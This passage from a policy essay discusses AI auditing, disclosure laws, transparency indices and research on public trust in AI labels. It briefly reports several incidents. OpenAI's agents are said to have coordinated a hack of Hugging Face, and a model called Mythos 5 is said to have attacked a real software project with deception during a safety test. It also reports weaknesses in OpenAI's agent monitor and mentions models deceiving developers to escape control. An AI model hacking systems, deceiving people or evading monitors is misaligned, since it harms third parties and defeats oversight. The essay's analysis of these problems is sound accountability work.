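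A more familiar problem is that developers pay their auditors. Factories in Gujarat got flattering audits when they chose and paid the auditors. The Illinois law requires auditors to have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier. But the developer still hires the auditor, so an auditor who expects to be hired again has a reason to please the developer.

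METR avoids part of this problem by taking no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. Such help can be worth a lot of money. In August, two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It examines how OpenAI's agents coordinated a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, and that the investigators ran their analysis on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

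The credits were probably a smaller conflict than a $400,000 fee would have been, because they paid for the inquiry and did not enrich the investigators. But OpenAI could presumably have ended the inquiry by withdrawing them. A separate concern is that a related model may share the blind spots of the agents it examines, or might conceivably describe their behaviour too favourably. Investigators could guard against this by giving a sample of the records to another company's model and to people, and comparing the answers.

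A common fund like Gujarat's, paid for by developers and run by a public body, would be better than either fees or favours. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $500,000 a year from a developer at the Illinois threshold, barely more than the credits for one inquiry, but $20 million from a developer with revenue of $20 billion. Smaller developers would have to pay a higher rate or be subsidised by the larger ones. Companies might also object to letting an auditor they did not choose read their most valuable secrets. That objection would be easier to meet if they could reject an auditor for a specific conflict of interest, but not for being strict.

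A company can withhold access as well as money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, can do little without access to companies, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect that access in future. A legal right to see the records would solve this problem, but a common fund would not. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the Illinois bill, the law sets requirements for auditors' access.

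Customers and insurers could also give companies reasons to accept audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy and decide which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies. Both ideas could work sooner than legislation. But insurers care about losses they would have to pay for, so they would have little reason to pay an auditor to investigate the risk of a catastrophe too large for any policy to cover.

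### Who sets the scope, and who acts on the findings

Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion about it. The reason may have been innocent, but outsiders can't tell, and a company that can remove topics during an audit could use that power to hide bad results. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors adjust the scope as problems emerge, and would have standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Publishing the agreed scope before the work begins would also let everyone see what was later removed.

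After an audit, someone has to decide how much to publish. Illinois requires a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the audit results. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. A government reader with the full report could check whether each redaction protected a real secret or only spared the company embarrassment. But that reader would need enough expertise to follow the evidence, and every additional copy makes a leak more likely.

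Cotra wants auditors to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that other people can tell careful auditors from lazy ones, which they couldn't do from a verdict alone. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to this standard. It included an appendix on its methods, but not the instructions the investigators gave their AI tools. The assessment of Anthropic fell much further short, which suggests that openness is easiest when an incident is already public and hardest when the evidence concerns how to build better models.

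Even a well-supported finding may have no effect. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found weaknesses in it. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its live systems, but that METR had not verified this. A hospital inspector or factory auditor would normally return to check, and an agreement with an AI company should include a return visit.

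Anthropic's threshold raises a similar problem, because the company both wrote it and decides whether it has been met. The week METR published its assessment, Anthropic had said in a filing for its planned share listing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, thought the company already had. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's work may have influenced that decision, but METR had no power to require it.

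In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest developer the law covers. A large company might rather pay the fine than delay a profitable model by a week. An auditor may also find that a developer fully complied with a framework that required too little. The auditor could recommend a better framework, but the attorney general could act only if the existing one broke the law.

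## What providers must disclose

An auditor can read a developer's confidential records, but most people who rely on an AI system see only what its provider publishes or gives them. Providers decide much of what to disclose. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written rules for the rest, but have already postponed or repealed some of them.

### Four kinds of information and who receives them

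A provider can disclose how it designed a system, which procedures it follows, how the system performed in tests, and what harm it has caused in use. The value of each depends on who receives it. A regulator with engineers can use a thousand-page design file that would be useless to a patient. The table shows the main disclosure duties. It omits auditors because they may see any of this information, depending on their contract or, in Illinois, on the law.

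| | Public | Deployer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | EU: summary of a general-purpose model's training content | EU: intended purpose and limits; US hospital software: "model cards", until 28 December 2026 | EU: technical documentation, on request |
| Procedures | California and New York: safety framework | EU: how staff should oversee and maintain the system | EU: description of risk management |
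| Test results | New York City: summary of a bias audit; California: summary of risk assessments for new models | EU: accuracy in the vendor's tests | EU: signed test reports; California: risks from models used inside the company |
| Harm in use | California: a yearly anonymised summary, which the state writes | Very little | EU, California and New York: serious incidents |

Disclosure requirements are weakest for the information a hospital would care about most. A vendor that corrects a dangerous fault in its triage tool has to tell its European customers about the correction, but doesn't have to tell them how many patients the fault hurt at other hospitals.

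Providers also can't disclose risks they don't know about. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why firms that use AI may be unaware of its risks. A supplier may keep a known risk confidential, it may not realise that it has created one, or the risk may come from combining several suppliers' products and appear only in use. A duty to disclose helps with the first problem, but the other two require someone to monitor the system in use and report what they find to the suppliers.

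### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, which include sorting emergency patients. Before selling the triage tool in Europe, the vendor would have to write technical documentation covering the tool's purpose, main design choices, data, risk management and human oversight. The documentation must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, a record of later changes, and a plan for monitoring the tool in use. The vendor must keep this documentation for ten years.

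Authorities can ask for this file, but the hospital has no right to it. For most uses on the list, providers assess their own compliance, so it is quite possible that nobody outside the company will read the file until something goes wrong. (A triage tool may be an exception, if the law on medical devices already requires an outside review.)

The hospital gets instructions for use instead. These must state the tool's accuracy, when it is known to be risky, and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. They must also explain how staff should oversee the tool and collect its logs. This is much closer to what a buyer needs. But the accuracy figure comes from the vendor, and Epic's figures for its sepsis model show that such a figure may be a poor guide to a tool's accuracy at a new hospital.

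If the tool seriously harms someone, the vendor must tell the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if a person has died.

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation or inform the companies that build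 on them, unless the model is in the systemic-risk group.

These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The high-risk duties were also due to begin in August 2026, but the standards that companies would use to comply were late. The EU's 2026 amendments (the Digital Omnibus) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices. A triage tool could arguably fall under either date. The amendments also let more mid-sized firms write simplified technical documentation.

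EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but not its duties for general-purpose models. In December 2026, therefore, a company that sells a language model in Europe has to document it, while a vendor that uses the same model to sort emergency patients does not yet have to meet the high-risk duties. The delay also gives vendors a reason to launch early and then change little, because systems already on sale when the high-risk duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

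### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act has similar thresholds and also requires a published framework.

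| Rule | Who must comply | Start | Time allowed for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers of any size | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for some widespread or infrastructure failures |
| EU, systemic-risk models | Providers of models above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025 | "Without undue delay" |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
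| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, with similar thresholds | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

After 72 hours, a developer will often know what its model did but not why. New York's shorter deadline is better for warning others who may face the same danger, and California's longer one is better for learning the cause. A short first report followed by a fuller one would serve both purposes.

The bigger weakness in California's law is its definition of a reportable incident. In most cases, an incident counts only if someone has died or been injured, or if a catastrophic risk has come about. The definition also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Mythos 5's attack on a real software project during the UK AI Security Institute's test would probably not have qualified, because it hurt nobody and the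 model's deception was aimed at outsiders. People in aviation learn a lot from confidential reports of near misses, but California will receive few such reports about AI because its law mostly requires reporting only after harm has occurred.

Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This at least lets an investigator compare the full version with the public one later.

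### What an incident count needs beside it

From 2027, California will publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents reported to it. SB 53 does not require developers to disclose how often people used the models involved, and without that number the incident count could easily mislead. Suppose a health regulator published the following figures for two triage tools.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
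| Missed emergencies | 40 | 8 |
| Patients assessed | 4,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Missed emergencies per 100,000 patients | 1 | 4 |
| Critically ill patients among them | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed emergencies per 1,000 critically ill patients | 1 | 0.8 |

Among patients whom a tool could dangerously miss, the two tools do about equally well, and with only eight cases for tool B, chance could explain the small difference. The first row alone makes tool A look five times as dangerous as tool B. Tool A looks four times as safe per patient because tool B's customers are large trauma centres, where 5% of arrivals are critically ill, compared with 1% at tool A's hospitals.

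Even the last row is accurate only if hospitals find every miss. If tool A's customers follow up all their patients and tool B's follow up a quarter, tool B may really have missed about 32 emergencies, or 3.2 per 1,000. A useful disclosure must therefore include the number of uses, the kind of patients and the method used to find errors.

If regulators judged the vendor mainly on such results, its paperwork would change considerably. Minutes of design meetings, staff training records and essays on why the team chose one kind of model would lose most of their purpose as disclosures, although the team might still want them. The essential records would be these:

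- the number of patients the tool assessed, by hospital and version;
- a log showing when each hospital received each version, since otherwise nobody can tell which one made an error;
- the test protocol, which defines an error and says who checks for it, written before the results arrive;
- every known incident, with the method of finding incidents.

The vendor doesn't have most of this information today, because the patients are at the hospital. It would have to negotiate contracts for hospitals to report outcomes, and protect the extra medical data. This would probably cost more than writing the old documents. The vendor would also still have to disclose some design records. The statement of intended use determines which patients to count, the data records help explain why the tool does worse for some groups, and a hazard analysis is still the best evidence about errors too rare to count.

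A Medicare pilot gives some idea of what outcome records can reveal. In six states, AI vendors help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments before patients receive them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), they show that in the first three months the government sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and denials that looked wrong. The government did not announce the demands.

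In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the total to 84%, so reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the software had not. The software was not necessarily wrong that often, since its job may have been to pass every doubtful case to a person. But outsiders have good reason to want the 58% figure, because vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denials, and they could not have worked it out from any description of the software's design.

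### Model cards for hospital software

The United States has tried requiring developers to tell hospitals how their systems are designed, and is about to stop. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals had it, according to the proposal in the Federal Register (2025), so a rule about certified software reaches almost every hospital in the country.

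In 2023 ONC issued the HTI-1 rule. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to show users 31 "source attributes", which together work as a model card. They include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks, how well it performed and how the developer will monitor it. The rule also required developers to manage the tool's risks.

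In December 2025 ONC proposed a second rule, HTI-5, to undo this as part of a much larger deregulation. Healthcare Dive reported that the proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The final rule removes only 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026), *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. But it still completely removes both model cards and the risk management duties for predictive tools, according to Pennic (2026), *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The final rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old duties formally last until then.

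ONC argues that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. When it made the proposal, it also pointed out that no public evidence showed the cards had improved care. It estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $1.55 billion, and in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) it predicts that developers will have more time to help hospitals with their particular needs.

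Most of the public comments opposed removing the cards. Nonalgorithmic reports that some pointed out that the cards' real readers are the hospital procurement, governance and safety teams who decide whether to switch a tool on. ONC points to the FDA, but the FDA may never look at many decision-support tools because they fall outside its review.

The critics are right that a nurse with a full waiting room will not open a description of training data, but somebody should read it before the nurse relies on the product. However, nobody seems to have shown that hospital committees rejected or repaired tools because of what they read in the cards. The duty had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it, which was hardly long enough to find out. ONC could instead have required developers to send the cards to each hospital before purchase, rather than display them to clinicians.

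A hospital can still write the 31 attributes into its contract and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital network will probably get them, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power with a company like Epic. Under HTI-1, it did not need bargaining power to get the attributes.

### A hiring law that employers could exempt themselves from

New York City has required outcome figures from employers since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates or employees must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or gives them high scores. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

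Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance in their 2024 study *Null Compliance*. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit summaries (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer whose recruiters make the final choice can often conclude that its tool is not covered, and it does not have to tell anyone. Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that uses no AI from one that ignores the law, so the researchers could not calculate a compliance rate.

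An employer with poor results also has a strong reason not to publish them. Publishing a low ratio could give evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, while the fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. The published audits may therefore come mainly from employers whose tools did well.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints, but rejected applicants cannot know that software made the decision if the employer never sent the notice.

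### Scoring companies on what they publish

Researchers have also tried to put pressure on AI companies by ranking their openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by a Stanford-led group of academics, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no items about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. The December 2025 edition covered 13 companies, including IBM, which scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney, which each scored 14.

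The rise in 2024 happened largely because the researchers invited each company to submit a report. In response, companies disclosed an average of about 17 items each that they had not made public before. The later fall is harder to interpret because the 2025 edition had tougher items and included new companies, but the drop would probably have been smaller if openness had become a habit. Companies shared least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. Outcome-based assurance would most need the information about use and effects.

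Promises to a government did somewhat better than this, judging by public evidence. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues split these into 30 indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had kept its promises. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

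A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate evidence from the company itself, not that it broke its promise. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some may have good security and sensibly avoid describing it. Wang and colleagues note that others largely do not develop models, so the commitment hardly suited them. Apple had also signed less than six months before the cut-off.

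Those explanations excuse some of the companies, but they also show what was wrong with the pledges. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and nobody had specified what evidence would show that a company had kept its promise. Even a perfect score would not show that the pledges changed anything, since a company could have been doing the same work already. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after signing, companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to show what they would not have done otherwise.

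### Grades in restaurant windows

Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of disclosure that worked. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card with a large A, B or C to display near the entrance, based on an inspector's score out of 100. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose after the cards appeared and that customers began to respond to hygiene. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. Jin and Leslie could not fully explain this drop by diners moving to cleaner restaurants, so they concluded that restaurants had also cleaned their kitchens.

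In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the health result with more data. They found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness once they accounted for a very large salmonella outbreak that had struck Southern California before the grades began. Illness fell after the outbreak even in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

Grades can also rise without cleaner kitchens, if inspectors become reluctant to give an 89 when 90 earns an A. The cards therefore changed what restaurants and customers did, but it is doubtful whether they prevented illness. The scores measure process, based on how a kitchen looked to an inspector, and a better score is worth having only if it leads to fewer sick diners.

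Restaurant grades, though only partly successful, achieved more than Local Law 144. A diner sees the grade when choosing where to eat, understands it at once and can walk to the restaurant next door. County staff assign the grade, and a restaurant cannot exempt itself. Under Local Law 144, a job applicant would have to find a table of ratios on a company's website, and is rarely in a position to reject the employer because of it.

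In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil reached a similar conclusion from a much wider range of disclosure schemes. Information changes behaviour when its readers use it in a decision they already make, and when those who disclose it then notice the readers' response and act on it. The readers need not be the general public. A hospital committee choosing between two triage tools is in much the same position as the diner, provided it receives the figures before it signs and both vendors calculated them in the same way.

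The figure still has to be hard to improve without improving the system. Surgeons with published death rates could improve their figures by avoiding frail patients, and a triage vendor could improve its own by avoiding trauma centres or persuading customers not to look for missed emergencies. A regulator could limit this by having someone other than the vendor follow up a random sample of patients at every hospital that uses the tool, then publishing the result beside the vendor's figure.

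## Whether assurance earns public trust and deserves it

Patients cannot compare vendors' error rates the way a hospital committee can before it buys a triage tool, and most would not want to. They already trust institutions to check tap water, medicines and aircraft. Assurance could let people rely on AI in the same way, but they may also trust a nearly meaningless certificate or ignore an informative one.

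### Why patients don't need to read the file

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) argue that research on trust in AI usually focuses on the wrong person, a user who studies a system and decides whether to rely on it. But a patient doesn't choose the triage tool, may not know it exists, and will encounter many other AI systems that nobody has time to assess one by one. In their words, "The general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." People therefore judge AI as an institution, by which Knowles and Richards mean the rules for AI and the bodies that enforce them, not any particular company.

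In one account that draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, people look for three things in an institution: symbols that outsiders can read, like a doctor's white coat; norms with visible consequences for anyone who breaks them; and people with enough power to impose those consequences. AI had little of this in 2021. Companies had published plenty of ethical principles, but nobody had settled what would count as evidence of "fairness", and existing laws were hard to enforce against AI.

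Knowles and Richards value documentation because an expert auditor can use it to catch a bad system. They doubt the popular comparison between AI documentation and nutrition labels, since few members of the public could interpret the documentation. They want auditors' decisions to accumulate like case law, so that an auditor of a new triage tool, for example, could compare it with one that an earlier auditor rejected. They also want regulators and companies to announce when they withdraw a harmful system, because this shows people that someone is checking.

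More surprisingly, they think explaining a model's inner workings to the public could reduce trust, because it implies that checking the model is the public's job. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it. Another weakness of their account is that an institution can look as if it works when it doesn't. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had clear rules, expert staff and strong powers, and passengers had no way of knowing what it had missed.

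### When publishing more doesn't help

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long criticised the idea that institutions can win trust by publishing more about themselves. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) points out that readers often cannot tell who compiled the information, question the author or check the claims. Openness can also make people less candid. Employers write bland references when they know that others will read them, and a triage vendor might write bland incident reports for the same reason.

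In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill says accountability should give professionals a reason to behave well and give everyone else evidence they can use to decide whom to trust. A system can do the first without the second, as with medical consent forms. Doctors who are probably trustworthy have to hand out forms that many patients can't follow. The signature protects the doctor from liability, but the patient might have trusted the doctor more after a short, honest explanation.

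O'Neill's argument is weaker where it links audit to falling trust. O'Neill finds it striking that reported trust fell in the decades when audit spread, and suspects that audit was the wrong remedy. But in 2002 O'Neill had argued that polls are poor evidence of falling trust, since people who say they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) reports that polls have changed little in recent years. If trust has not fallen much, audit cannot have done it much harm.

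Whatever the polls show, more trust is a bad goal, because people can trust too much as well as too little. Investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff should have been less trusting, while parents who refused the measles vaccine should have been more so. O'Neill's goal is "well placed trust and well placed mistrust", which requires evidence of honesty, competence and reliability that ordinary people can assess.

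O'Neill agrees with Knowles and Richards that the public can't do an auditor's work, but they would probably want different things from the hospital. Knowles and Richards might be satisfied if patients knew that a capable auditor had seen everything and could stop the tool. O'Neill warns against providing "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters", so patients should also be able to ask how often the tool misses an emergency and get an answer that someone outside the hospital could check. The second standard is better because it gives patients some protection if the auditor is weak.

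### What patients look for on a label

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), Zhu, Stroud and colleagues tested which information affects patients' choices about medical AI. They recruited 340 US patients from a volunteer registry and described an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. Participants saw 16 pairs of labels and chose which device they would trust more and which they would rather use. The table gives the change in the probability of choosing a device, in percentage points.

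| Information on the label | Versions compared | Trust | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | Mentioned or not | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Accuracy | High or low | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Checks by the patient's own clinician | Mentioned or not | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care | Mentioned or not | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data sharing | Opt-in or opt-out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Endorsement by medical experts | Mentioned or not | +7.3 | +9.0 |
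| Validation | External or internal | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Safety audits | Proactive or reactive | +0.1 | +0.7 |

The first row supports Knowles and Richards, since approval raised trust more than anything else on the label. Both versions in the last row promised audits, so that row doesn't show that patients are indifferent to safety procedures. Participants might have reacted strongly to a device with no audits at all.

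The small effect of external validation is more worrying. External validation, which means testing a model at another hospital, exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model, but the phrase probably means little to most patients. They may also read too much into approval. It raised trust most, but it is weak evidence that patients will do better, because AI devices in the United States have rarely needed a trial that measured patient outcomes to get it.

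In a second experiment, the same people rated four labels one at a time, which is closer to how patients encounter a device. Approval raised the odds of greater willingness to use the device by 73% and cut the odds of wanting a second opinion by 37%. Its effect on trust in the device's results was smaller and could have been due to chance. High accuracy raised both trust and willingness. The benefit over usual care had mattered when people compared two labels, but here it had no clear effect on trust or willingness. About 78% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree and none used a real device, so the exact figures may not apply to an emergency department.

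### Seals and mathematical proofs

Earlier studies of AI seals had mixed results. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high, but they eased worries about personal data more than worries about performance. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted AI systems to have mathematical verification, although they understood that kind of seal least.

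*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether such a proof would change what people did. The study asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to let an adviser invest some of it. One group read about an AI adviser with no quality checks. A second group read that TÜV, a well-known German inspection body, had certified the AI, and a third read that it had been proved correct using mathematical methods. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

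| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no checks mentioned | 3.16 | €51,700 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,500 |
| AI, proved correct | 3.04 | €56,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,700 |

None of the differences among the three AI groups was statistically significant, though the study could have missed a modest effect on investment. The proof did make people feel they understood the adviser better, even though few could have followed it.

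Ignoring the proof may have been sensible. A proof of this kind can guarantee that a cautious customer will always get a low-risk portfolio, whatever else the customer enters, but not that the portfolio will make a profit. The descriptions also included warnings about what each check left out, which may have weakened the effect of both checks.

Results had much more influence. Tausch and colleagues next told participants that the investment had either gained 10% a year for five years or lost 3% a year, and trust differed substantially between the two groups. But one result is poor evidence of an adviser's skill, and the description attributed the result partly to the market. So people who judge by outcomes can also place trust badly if they see only one outcome and don't know how much of it was luck.

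The method of comparison may explain why approval mattered so much to Zhu and colleagues' participants and certification so little here. The American patients saw two labels side by side, which draws attention to any difference, while each German participant saw only one adviser. People may also give more weight to a regulator's approval than to a certificate a company sought for itself.

### Trusting, using and relying well

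These experiments mostly measured what people said about trust or said they would do. Neither shows whether people rely on a system when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong. Suppose the triage tool assesses 100 patients and gets 90 right. The nurses correct every mistake they spot, but occasionally overrule good advice. The hospital then adds a convincing explanation to each recommendation.

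| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed, out of 90 | 85 | 89 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Total recommendations followed | 89 | 98 |
| Patients given the right urgency level | 91 | 90 |

In a survey, the nurses would probably report trusting the tool more, and the log would show that they followed its advice more often. But they would now follow its advice in nine of the ten cases it got wrong, instead of four, and some of those patients could need emergency care.

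Earlier research suggests that this can happen. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the combined results of person and AI. In another 2021 study, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices using a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. Both studies used much simpler systems than today's, but current models write more fluent explanations, which people may find even more persuasive.

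The evidence on seals is less direct. Zhu and colleagues found that approval made people less inclined to seek a second opinion. Skipping one saves time if the device is right, but a second opinion may be the patient's best chance of finding out that it is wrong.

Lowering people's trust in a chatbot does not necessarily reduce its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to take the user's side and had 2,610 people talk to it about a real personal conflict. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For some of these people, the banner also said that this can harm relationships and well-being. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw them were about as sure that they had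 been in the right as people who saw no banner, and no more willing to repair the relationship. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect.

The researchers conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection. The worry is reasonable, but the study doesn't rule out a useful effect. They had decided beforehand that a change of 0.15 standard deviations would matter, and the data for the stronger warning are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.20 in how right people felt.

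Explanations also had little effect on trust in symptom checkers. In Woodcock's *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2021), 750 people watched a chatbot diagnose either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much less familiar disease of the arteries. The type of explanation made no difference to trust for migraine. For temporal arteritis, the P value was 0.09, which is too high to support the paper's conclusion that some explanations produce significantly more trust.

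People often choose accuracy over an explanation when they can't have both. In seven studies with 2,475 participants, published in 2022, Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues found that people wanted AI to be interpretable, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But in those same conditions, they put accuracy first if they had to choose. This fits the philosophical case for relying on opaque tools with a good record. The studies measured preferences, though, and someone who prefers an accurate tool in a survey may still want reasons after being rejected on the basis of its output.

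### People with reason to distrust the institution

A seal depends on its issuer's reputation, so it helps least when the issuer has let people down. It may even backfire. *Why So Skeptical?*, a 757-person online experiment on website seals, found that scepticism led people to suspect manipulation, mistrust the provider and feel less protected.

Such scepticism can be well founded. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis without treating them, long after penicillin became available. The economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated in 2018 that older Black men saw doctors less after the study became public, and that life expectancy at 45 for Black men fell by up to 1.5 years. Their mistrust was reasonable, but it kept some of them from care that would have helped. To trust a label announcing federal approval, their families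 would have to rely on the same government. Dutch families the tax authority wrongly treated as fraudsters might feel similarly about a state certificate for an AI system.

A product can also deserve less trust from one group than from another. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues studied pulse oximeters, the finger clips that hospitals use to estimate oxygen in the blood. When the clip read 92% to 96%, a blood test showed a level below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. A triage tool that used these readings would inherit the error, and so would a simple safety guard based on them. A Black patient would therefore have reason to doubt that the tool's average accuracy applied to them.

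Zhu and colleagues found that approval made people with a routine check-up in the past year 18.7 percentage points more likely to choose a device, compared with 4.0 points for everyone else. People who skip check-ups may lack time or money, so the smaller effect among them does not necessarily mean that they distrust regulators. Mistrust of medicine, which the researchers measured separately, did not clearly change the effect.

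Publicising the same seal more widely is unlikely to persuade people who distrust its issuer. Separate results for their group would be better evidence, particularly if an organisation they already trust helped choose the auditor and could see the data. Some patients will still refuse the tool, and a hospital should offer them an assessment without it.

### What redress adds

A tool that makes one dangerous error in 10,000 cases has a good record, and its vendor may have complete documentation, but neither helps the patient affected by that error. That patient needs someone to investigate, correct the decision if there is still time, and pay for the harm. The promise of redress can also give people a reason to rely on a tool before anything goes wrong. *A Point of View*, an essay on trust and trustworthiness, gives the example of a shop that offers to take back unwanted goods without asking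 questions. The offer shows that the shop is confident in what it sells.

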